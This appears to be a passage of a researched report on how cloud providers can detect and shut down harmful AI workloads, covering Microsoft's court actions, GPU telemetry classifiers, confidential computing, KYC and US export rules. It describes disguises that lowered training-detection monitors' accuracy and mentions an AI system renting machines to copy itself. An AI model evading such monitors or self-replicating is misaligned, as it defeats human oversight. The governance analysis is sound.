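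The lawsuit did help to identify people. Microsoft started with ten unknown defendants and by February had named four, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced one person in Illinois and another in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois.

When the case became public, some suspected members of the group emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and one email mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users. Other people published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft presents this reaction as proof that lawsuits deter abusers. The members were clearly rattled, but Microsoft also warns in its complaint that they would probably start again if they got more stolen keys.

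No judgment or arrest in the Storm-2139 case appears to have been reported. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions only the seizure. Microsoft's account of Storm-2139 therefore remains a set of allegations, although nobody has publicly offered a different account. The list does report arrests and prison sentences in other cases. Nigerian police made arrests in December 2025 over RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for stealing passwords, and an Egyptian court jailed members of a similar group for two to three years in February 2026.

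### Why a host needs a court

Microsoft could cancel keys to its own service without asking anyone, but it did not control the rest of the operation, which used a server at AWS and connections through Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic. One defendant had also built a version for Google Cloud that apparently used stolen Google credentials. If Microsoft had only replaced its customers' keys, the group could have kept distributing its software to anyone with new keys.

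AWS could have closed the server under its own terms, but Microsoft couldn't force it to. A court order forces the host to act, and it probably also makes it harder for the customer to sue the host for complying. According to Security Affairs' *Microsoft dismantled malware-signing network Fox Tempest*, such lawsuits are useful in practice because they give Microsoft grounds to seize web addresses and to press other hosts to switch off whatever is still running.

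Seizing a domain name, or web address, stops visitors from reaching a site by that name, but the computers behind the site keep running until their host turns them off. Under a seizure order, the name is disabled or transferred to the company that sued. This is done by either the registry, which keeps the master list of names for an ending such as .org, or the registrar, which sells names to the public. A seizure order works well against a shop that needs customers to find it, but it would do much less against an AI agent that was already running and didn't need a public address.

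Going to court also has the advantage of surprise. In urgent cases, a judge can issue a restraining order after hearing only the plaintiff, so the defendants learn of it when their site goes offline. Marketplaces normally email the customer before acting.

Court orders can also preserve evidence. In a June 2026 case against the makers of two malware programs, Microsoft asks in its *Amadey StealC* notice for an injunction that would prevent anyone from changing the seized domains without a court order and require their contents to be kept. Masada expected the Storm-2139 website to yield evidence about who ran the operation and how they made money.

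A host needs a legal claim of its own to get any of these results. Microsoft's claims in the Storm-2139 case concerned its computers, software, trademark and contracts, and the celebrities shown in the images were not plaintiffs. If a customer used a properly licensed model on a rented machine and harmed only third parties, the host might be able to sue only for breach of its terms.

Some defendants also disobey court orders. In July 2024 the law firm Cahill (2024) won Microsoft a second injunction against three people in Vietnam who had violated the first. They had used bots to create hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts, which other criminals used for ransomware and other attacks. Microsoft credits its action against the group with cutting fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, though that still leaves many fake accounts.

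A court order can also hurt innocent people. In 2014, a Microsoft seizure aimed at malicious software cut off paying users of No-IP, a service that gives computers a lasting internet name, according to their comments on Krebs on Security (2014). One reported losing a game server. The No-IP users were in much the same position as Railway's customers, except that a court had approved the shutdown.

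### RedVDS

RedVDS was a small cloud provider for criminals. It rented out virtual machines running unlicensed copies of Windows for as little as $24 a month, and most customers paid in cryptocurrency. They used the machines to send fraudulent emails and to break into other people's email accounts, where they waited for a large payment to be due and then sent false bank details. Some used ChatGPT to write convincing English, and others used AI to copy faces and voices. One victim, the Alabama drug company H2-Pharma, lost more than $7.3 million.

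On 14 January 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced lawsuits in the United States and, for the first time, in Britain. It seized the two domains that RedVDS used for its shop and customer portal. Euronews' *European schools and businesses hit as Microsoft disrupts global cybercrime subscription service* (2026) reported that German police seized the main server and that Europol was working with Microsoft to take down the many other servers in Europe. heise online's *Raid in Germany* reported that the main server was in a data centre in Limburg. Police arrested nobody and presumed that the suspects were in the Middle East.

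The number of machines that went offline is not public. Reports of the case often mention more than 2,600 virtual machines, but that is how many sent fraudulent emails to Microsoft's customers in a single month.

Microsoft took part as a victim and as the owner of Windows, and nothing suggests that it had hosted RedVDS. *Fraud as a service*, by Walsh, Mercer and Bugg, says the British claim was apparently about pirated Windows Server software. RedVDS had existed since 2019. It owned no data centres and rented its servers from companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands, according to The Record's *Microsoft disrupts RedVDS cybercrime platform behind $40 million in scam losses*.

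For about six years, RedVDS found companies willing to rent it machines. These companies may have had no idea what it was doing, because they dealt with RedVDS rather than its users, and RedVDS kept very few records. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful AI model could use the same arrangement, although AI chips are much more expensive and harder to get than RedVDS's cheap machines.

*Disrupting RedVDS*, a June 2026 review by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), does not mention the service returning. This is weak evidence that it stayed down, because the review relies mainly on Microsoft's own reports. GASA expects criminals to move to other services anyway. By September, Microsoft and Google were jointly taking down another marketplace that sold virtual machines to criminals, as Cawley (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines*.

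### Fox Tempest

Software companies sign their programs with digital certificates, and Windows treats signed programs as more trustworthy. From May 2025, the group Fox Tempest obtained certificates through Artifact Signing, one of Microsoft's own cloud services, and charged other criminals thousands of dollars to sign malicious programs with them. Its customers included a ransomware group that had attacked schools and hospitals.

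Microsoft first acted alone against Fox Tempest. It had been tracking the group since September 2025, according to Malpedia, a database of malicious software, and in October it revoked more than 200 certificates. The group continued; it had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts for organisations, so it could presumably lose many and still have others. In February 2026 it moved to virtual machines at other hosting companies, beyond Microsoft's direct control.

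A judge in New York signed a restraining order on 8 May, according to Hoodline's *Microsoft torches Fox Tempest ring that put ransomware in disguise* (2026). Eleven days later, Microsoft announced in *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) that it had seized Fox Tempest's website, taken hundreds of the group's virtual machines offline and blocked a site that held its code. Microsoft also revoked more than 1,000 certificates, according to its *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026).

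On 22 May the court replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which ordered the registrar GoDaddy and the hosting company Cloudzy to keep the group from regaining control of its domain. The judge cited Microsoft's failed efforts of October 2025 as a reason to intervene, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. This is the clearest evidence that a host's own powers can be too weak to stop abuse, even when the abuse involves its own service.

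The order came about eight months after Microsoft began tracking Fox Tempest and three months after the group moved its machines. Fox Tempest then tried to shift its operations and customers to another company's signing service. Microsoft has not said whether the group succeeded, but expected it to try to rebuild.

| | Storm-2139 | RedVDS | Fox Tempest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sold | AI images made with stolen keys | Virtual machines for fraud | Signatures that made malicious programs look safe |
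| When the action became public | January 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| What Microsoft and its partners seized | A website | Two domains and the main server | A website |
| Machines taken offline | No figure published | No total published | Hundreds |
| What happened next | No return reported | No return reported by June 2026 | An attempt to move to another signing service |

### Google and Amazon

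Google has brought similar lawsuits against the operators of botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. In a 2025 case over the BadBox 2.0 botnet, the court found that the defendants probably would not pay damages if they lost, according to Counsel Stack's *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025). The judge treated this as a reason to stop them immediately instead of leaving Google to seek damages later.

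The Storm-2139 lawsuit might end like an earlier Google case. In December 2021, Google got a restraining order against the alleged operators of another botnet. Two of them failed to respond, then appeared and argued that the court had no power over them. SDNY Blog reported that the judge eventually entered a default judgment, a ruling against a party that has not properly defended itself. Such a judgment can make an injunction permanent, but it is hard to collect damages from someone abroad who refuses to pay.

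Neither case involved a hosted AI model. Amazon does not appear to have announced a lawsuit like the Storm-2139 case over models on AWS.

### The missing case

The Storm-2139 defendants used accounts belonging to paying customers, who were their victims. RedVDS was not known to be a Microsoft customer. Fox Tempest comes closest to a dispute between a host and its customer, because the group had opened accounts and Microsoft sued it for breach of contract, among other things. But the group had opened those accounts using shell companies and forged identity documents.

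A host acting against a genuine customer would know the customer's name, and its contract would usually let it suspend the service without going to court. But the customer would have lawyers and could dispute the host's account of the facts, as Parler did. Judges issue orders without hearing the other side mainly when a warning would let the defendant escape or destroy evidence. That would be hard to argue about a well-known software company with an office and employees, even if its medical model were faulty.

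## What can a provider see of AI run on rented GPUs?

A provider that rents out GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) can see how many a customer has, how much power they draw and how much data they send and receive. From this, it can usually tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, but not whether a running model is doing harm, which depends on what people ask it and what they do with the answers. The provider could learn more by reading the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, but a customer can prevent this by using confidential computing.

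### Signals that don't require reading customer data

To bill customers, a host records which chips each one rented, how many and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours rented gives an upper limit on the computing a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. A US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report runs above that size. Very few customers rent that many chips, so a host could identify those such a rule might cover from its billing records alone.

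Hosts also monitor their machines to keep them working. In six interviews with providers, Heim and colleagues learned that many already collect data on how busy the chips are and how the machines communicate.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether the chips trained a model, ran one or sat idle |
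| Utilisation (how busy the chips are) | A steady heavy load, which is typical of large training runs | What the chips are calculating |
| Memory use | Roughly how large a model the chips could be holding | Which model it is |
| Power draw | Whether the chips are working, and in what rhythm | The content of the work |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines share a job, and how they divide it | The purpose of the job |
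| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether outsiders may be using a model, and which addresses the machine contacts | What the encrypted messages contain |

Power use can help a provider tell training from inference, which is when a model answers users' questions. The chips in a large training job work in step, so their power use peaks together. When a model serves many users, the peaks come at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding from cloud data centres that training left about 3% of the power supply to spare, compared with about 21% for inference.

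Traffic between machines can reveal even more. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud engineers and Hong Kong researchers built to find out why customers' training jobs were running slowly. The provider knew which machines each customer had rented, but not which jobs were running on them. The system first groups the chips that exchange data, since chips working on different jobs don't need to communicate. It then uses the size and timing of the messages to work out how each job is divided. With one minute of traffic, it identified the training jobs and their division of labour with 100% accuracy. However, this was a platform for training, and its customers had no reason to disguise their work.

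### How a classifier tells training from inference

When a model answers a question, the chips run the calculation through the model in one direction, called the forward pass. Each step of training includes a forward pass and two further stages. In the backward pass, the chips work out how each weight should change, and in the optimiser update they change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it. The optimiser update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the power draw dips briefly at each step.

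To build a classifier, researchers record chips doing known work and cut the recordings into windows of a few seconds. For each window they calculate features, such as the average power, how much it varies and how regularly the pattern repeats. They then train the classifier on these features, with each window labelled by the work the chip was doing. The classifier is often a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

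In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Every second, they took nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, from counters that Nvidia builds into its chips. Their random forest classified 98.2% of the time windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work as training.

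They also tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguises, testing it on each family without first showing it examples from that family. The hardest disguises, which they designed using knowledge of the classifier, lowered detection to between 43% and 87%. But the classifier still caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. The multi-chip result matters more for powerful models, because nobody can train one on a single chip.

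A host can rely on these readings only if the customer can't falsify them, but the customer often controls the software that reports them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing the chip on small test problems instead, since a chip busy with other work should take longer.

Another solution is to measure the chip from outside. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and took 10 million samples a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other kinds of activity, such as idling. Their classifier used 30 features, mostly describing the frequencies in the current, to distinguish training, inference and other work. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. The optimiser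 update was the clearest sign of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even though it had no examples of the disguise being tested. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. When they added a rule to detect the dip in power during the update, that rose to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a customer who wants to hide a large training run may have to rent many more chips, which the host would see on the bill.

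Both of these classifiers need examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs only recordings of the work a customer has declared, in this case inference and idling, and flags anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. Run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method depends on an honest and complete recording of the declared work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

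These results are impressive, but they come from laboratories. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip and got one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a rate. If that rate held, a host with 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a real data centre, where customers use a far wider range of software and equipment.

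*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that classifying a workload as training or inference works only while the two leave distinct traces, and that they may converge as designs change. A more direct test would check whether the weights in memory are changing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a test could be feasible within three years.

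### Why the signals don't show harm

Learning that a customer is running a model helps only a little if a host wants to stop a harmful deployment, because thousands of other customers are running models too. When the company's medical model recommends a dangerous dose, the chips do the same kinds of multiplication as they would for a correct one, and the two answers may differ by a single digit. The company's power draw, memory use and traffic would look normal.

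The same is true when the harm comes from the user. A security tester hired by a hospital and a criminal attacking it can send much the same prompts. The difference is the hospital's permission, which leaves no trace in the hardware. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting malicious cyberactivity in an inference workload as an unsolved problem. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider could not act against a particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data.

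Encrypted traffic still reveals something about its content. Many chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used this to guess the topic of conversations with 28 commercial models. They asked each model 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with more than 11,000 questions on other subjects, and trained classifiers on the resulting traffic. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the classifiers for 17 of the models could find 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

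A host could try the same technique on its own customers, but it would first need a lot of example traffic from the model in question. It would also learn only the topic of a conversation, not the user's intent. Someone who asks whether money laundering is legal is more likely to be a law student or an accountant than a money launderer. McDonald and Bar Or also worked with providers on countermeasures, such as adding random padding to the messages, that weaken the technique but don't fully prevent it.

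The addresses a machine contacts can be more useful. If a rented machine suddenly tries to connect to thousands of hospital computers, the host has good reason to investigate, whether or not a model is behind it. Monitoring these addresses would help against some hacking and spam, but not against the medical company, whose machine exchanges ordinary messages with clinics.

### Virtual machines and bare metal

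How much more a host could find out depends on how it rents out the machine. With a virtual machine, the host controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical computer among customers. The host can normally use the hypervisor to read the virtual machine's memory, through which the prompts, answers and weights pass.

Google Cloud already uses this access for security. Its VM Threat Detection service periodically scans the memory of customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency miners and for rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. The service is on by default for organisations with the premium version of Google's security product, but they can turn it off. A similar scan could in principle look for a known dangerous model, but it would not show how the customer was using the model unless the host also read the prompts.

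According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't look at customers' data without permission unless they need to keep their systems healthy or the law compels them. What a provider sees of an ordinary virtual machine is therefore limited mostly by policy, which the provider could change or a court could override.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical computer that doesn't run the provider's hypervisor. The provider can still measure the computer's power use and network traffic and can switch it off, but ordinarily has no software that can read its memory. To find out which model is running, the provider would usually have to ask the customer or take the computer out of service and examine it.

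### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a customer's data and code secret even from the company that owns the machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how Nvidia's version works on the H100, because Nvidia has published few details. In outline, a confidential machine starts up as follows.

1. The main processor creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
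2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and checks that Nvidia has signed its internal software.
3. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they make the keys that encrypt everything they send each other.
4. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report on their identity and state. The GPU's signature depends on a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip when making it.
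5. The customer checks both reports from a distance, which is called remote attestation. If they are in order, the customer can safely send its weights and prompts.

From then on, a host that tries to read the machine's memory or tap the link to the GPU gets only encrypted data. The H100 must keep data unencrypted in its own memory while working on it, but the hardware blocks the host from reading that memory. A memory scan like Google's would find nothing, and Nvidia's detailed performance-measuring tools turn off in this mode.

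With confidential computing on, the host still knows who is paying, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid, reports that the chips draw about as much power in this mode as they do otherwise. A probe on the power cable could therefore probably still tell training from inference.

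The host can still turn the machine off, even though confidential computing takes away its best means of discovering a harmful model. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing protects the secrecy and integrity of the data, but not the availability of the service.

### What attestation can prove instead

Each report in the fourth step contains a measurement of the software loaded at the start. This measurement works like a fingerprint and changes if even one line of the program changes. The customer can show the report to someone else, such as the host or a regulator, who can then confirm which program is running without seeing any of the customer's data.

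If a regulator had tested and approved the medical company's program, the host could require the company, as a condition of the rental, to prove regularly that it was still running the approved version. The program would also have to check the fingerprint of the weights when it loaded them, or the company could run a different model in the same program. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could similarly prove that they had run a particular safety test, or had not trained on certain data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes certificates of this kind among its methods for checking that countries keep to an agreement.

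However, attestation proves only that a program is the one somebody expected. If the regulator had missed the fault in the dosing, the company could still prove that it was running the expected version, even though that version was faulty. A criminal could also produce a valid report about a program that nobody had examined. The host would then know only that it didn't recognise the program, which is true of most software its customers write.

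Attestation also requires trust in chipmakers. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and they reported the security problems they found to the company. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully tested these proofs about AI work in commercial use.

### What it costs in performance

Confidential computing slows a model down mainly because the machine has to encrypt data and commands on their way to the GPU. The calculations themselves take about as long as usual. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to a B200 chip took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 without it. This delay greatly slows a program that sends hundreds of separate commands for each fragment of text, but has little effect if the program bundles them together.

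This helps explain why the published figures vary so much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a loss of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as the chip handled more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses on a machine rented from Google Cloud. A small model's output fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (fragments of text) a second, and a larger model's fell 17%. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower speed.

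On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced inference performance by only 1–3% when they had set up the software well, but by 30–40% when they had not. It reduced training performance on eight chips by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they ran each comparison on the same machine and changed only the confidential mode. If they are right, the loss is now too small to deter either a bank that wants to protect its customers or a criminal who wants to hide from the host.

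### One dangerous customer in ten thousand

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous customers are rare. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are running something dangerous, and a detector that catches 99% of dangerous customers and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. No such detector exists, and its false-alarm rate would be a third of the rate Rahman and Tajdari achieved on the much easier task of recognising training.

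The detector would flag about ten dangerous customers (99% of 10) and about 1,000 honest ones (1% of 99,990), so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. If the host suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would also cut off those honest customers, some of which might be hospitals, or firms like Railway that have millions of users.

The host therefore needs a second check on the roughly 1,010 flagged customers. The table shows the results if this check also catches 99% of the dangerous customers it examines.

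| Stage | Dangerous customers | Honest customers | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| Still flagged if the second check wrongly flags 1% | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |
| Still flagged if the second check wrongly flags 0.1% | About 10 | About 1 | 91% |

To be right nine times out of ten, the second check must clear about 999 of the 1,000 honest customers while catching almost all of the dangerous ones. It must also make its mistakes for different reasons from the first. If the first check flagged a biology company because its work produces an unusual pattern of power use, another classifier using the same power readings would probably flag it too. If half of the honest customers failed the second check for this reason, about 500 would remain flagged, and only 2% of the flags would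 be correct.

A good second check would therefore use another kind of evidence, such as a victim's complaint, the customer's explanation or a check of the customer's identity. Most of these take time. At four hours per case, the 1,010 cases would take one investigator about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years.

The host could also make the detector stricter, so that it raised fewer false alarms but missed more dangerous customers. McDonald and Bar Or's one conversation in 10,000 is the same proportion as the ten dangerous customers here. A detector that performed as theirs did would wrongly flag nobody, but would find at most two of the ten.

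Checking fewer customers might work better. If only 1,000 customers rented enough chips to run the most powerful models, and all ten dangerous customers were among them, the first check would wrongly flag only about ten customers, and about half of its flags would be correct. Heim and colleagues propose something similar for very large users. The host would verify their identity, ask them to declare what they were doing, compare the declaration with the signals and investigate any mismatch. Checking only large users would miss a harmful model small enough to run on a few chips.

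### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring is easiest to justify when it uses billing records, which hosts already keep and which reveal little about the customer's business. Rahman and Tajdari make a similar argument for their nine readings, which measure the physical effects of the computation and contain no weights, training data or prompts.

But physical effects can reveal private information. Jiang and colleagues' system reconstructed how customers had divided up their training jobs, which customers normally keep from the host. *Energon* (2025) describes how one customer of a shared GPU could use power and temperature readings to infer the design of another customer's model. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), public clouds restrict access to such readings because they can expose sensitive behaviour.

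AI developers also have reason to worry because some of their cloud providers are competitors. Amazon and Google both sell their own models, and they could use detailed readings from the machines a rival rents to learn how it trains its models or how many people use them. Governments may want the records too. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used a foreign intelligence law to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

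These objections are weak against using billing records to find the largest customers, but stronger against continuous, detailed measurement of every chip. Detailed measurement can detect training fairly reliably, so it could be worth the intrusion if a law required developers to report large training runs. It is much harder to justify as a way to find harmful deployments, because customers would give up some of their secrets and the host would still need a complaint to learn that the medical model was recommending the wrong dose.

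## Do providers know who their customers are?

Cloud providers know how their customers pay but often don't know who owns or controls them. Anyone with an email address, a phone number and a payment card can usually open an ordinary account in a few minutes. No US law appears to require providers to verify every customer's identity. The closest requirement is an export rule of November 2026, under which data centres abroad must find out whether companies renting large numbers of AI chips have a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Without identity checks, a suspended customer may be able to return under another name, which makes a shutdown less effective.

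### What a new customer has to show

AWS asks a new customer for an email address, a postal address, a phone number and a payment card, and sends a code to check the phone number. A business also gives its name. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure ask for similar information. None of the three usually asks for a passport or for proof that a business exists.

A payment card is a partial check on a customer's identity, because the bank that issued it should have verified who the holder is. But it doesn't show that the holder is the person using the account, and a stolen card may work until its owner notices. New accounts also tend to start with little or no quota for AI chips, so customers have to request more, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions. Providers know their largest customers much better, because those customers negotiate contracts and deal with sales staff.

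Banks go further and run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what these might involve when a company rents a great deal of computing power. The host would collect the company's registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also collect the nationality, home address and government identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would then check these details against government registries and screen the names against sanctions and export-control lists.

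The checks would continue after the account opened. If a company had said it would only run a finished model, but its usage began to look like training, the host would check the company again. Egan and Heim expect companies to have the identity documents ready, because their banks already require them. A customer's stated purpose is much harder to verify, for the same reasons that a host can't tell from a chip's power use whether a model is doing harm.

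### Returning under another name

Suppose a host suspends a company whose model recommends dangerous doses of medicine. The owner kept a copy of the weights, so he registers a second company, gets another payment card and rents new machines from the same host. Patients could be getting the same advice again within days.

Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for one customer posing as several to get round their terms. A host might recognise a returning customer if he reuses a phone number, card or network address, but a careful one would change all three. He would have more trouble if the host verified beneficial ownership, because his own name would come up again.

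| What the host checks | What the owner needs in order to return |
|---|---|
| Email address and phone number | New ones, which cost very little |
| Payment card | Another card, perhaps a relative's |
| Company registration | A new company |
| Beneficial owners | Someone willing to pose as the owner, or forged documents |
| Beneficial owners, with a list shared between hosts | The same, even to start again at a different host |

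Knowing who owns an account also helps with the first suspension. A host that can link accounts to one owner can close them all at once, which might have helped Microsoft against Fox Tempest's many fraudulent accounts. A verified name helps the police or a court identify who is responsible. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft had to sue before it knew who the defendants were.

The last measure in the table, sharing information between hosts, is the hardest to achieve. Without it, a customer banned by one host can pass the next host's checks with genuine documents. Egan and Heim propose that hosts share information about customers who try to evade the checks, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They ask the government to publish guidance on what is allowed.

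### From the 2021 order to the Remote Access Security Act

For years, the US government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, took this position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

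President Trump took a first step on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, by signing Executive Order 13984. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was a response to hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets, and was not specifically about AI.

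Egan and Heim applied the idea to AI in 2023. They argued that renting chips to a foreign company is safer than selling them, because the provider can cut off access at any time. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China to build its own alternatives. They instead proposed identifying the largest users and letting the government restrict particular ones.

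Under Egan and Heim's know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, a host would check any customer whose computing use approached the amount used to train a model like GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Hosts could work out the total from their billing records. Egan and Heim were writing mainly about training and did not discuss the computing power used to run models. They did note that an AI system might try to rent machines to copy itself onto, which is directly relevant to deployment. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity could help prevent this.

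In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rule that the 2021 order had asked for. American hosts would have had to set up customer identification programmes, verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help hackers, a requirement that came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The proposal covered services on which customers run their own choice of software, so it might not have applied to a model marketplace such as Bedrock.

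The proposed duties concerned only foreigners, but a host would have had to ask all its customers for enough information to tell who was foreign. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when it had no way to check its users' nationality. The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. The 2021 order appears to remain in force.

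Congress has also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed either. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

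### The November 2026 chip rule

The government did not wait for Congress, and the rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, an unusual origin that Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign-linked companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust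 due diligence" on who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. They can't protect themselves by not asking, because US export law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Data centres that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent don't need a licence for those chips if the exporter files reports.

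Computing power counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Roughly 760 H200s would reach the threshold.

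That is small compared with the largest training runs. By Heim and colleagues' figures, 760 such chips would take more than 19 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. But 760 chips is far more than a harmful deployment might need, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b can run on a single chip of this kind. A customer using that model to write fraudulent emails would be hundreds of times below the rule's threshold, and the rule would not cover a customer from an unlisted country at any size.

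The rule also controls chips rather than the service of renting them out. BIS describes the new restriction as applying to overseas data centres, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals.

| US measure | What it asks for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Rules on verifying foreign cloud customers | Apparently in force, but hosts have no duties until there is a final rule |
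| Proposed rule of January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign customers by hosts and their foreign resellers | Apparently never made final |
| Remote Access Security Act | Power to control remote use of restricted chips | Passed by the House but apparently not the Senate |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Licences and ownership checks for data centres that serve large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

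Other export rules have pushed companies towards the same kind of checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China. One condition is that the buyer uses KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. In May, BIS stated that a sale to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever those customers operate.

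### Chip sellers choose the customers

Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips now go further than the law requires. They have told neoclouds that they won't supply them if any of the computing power goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia itself had set a looser limit, saying it would not sell to customers who rented more than half their chips to Chinese firms. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC.

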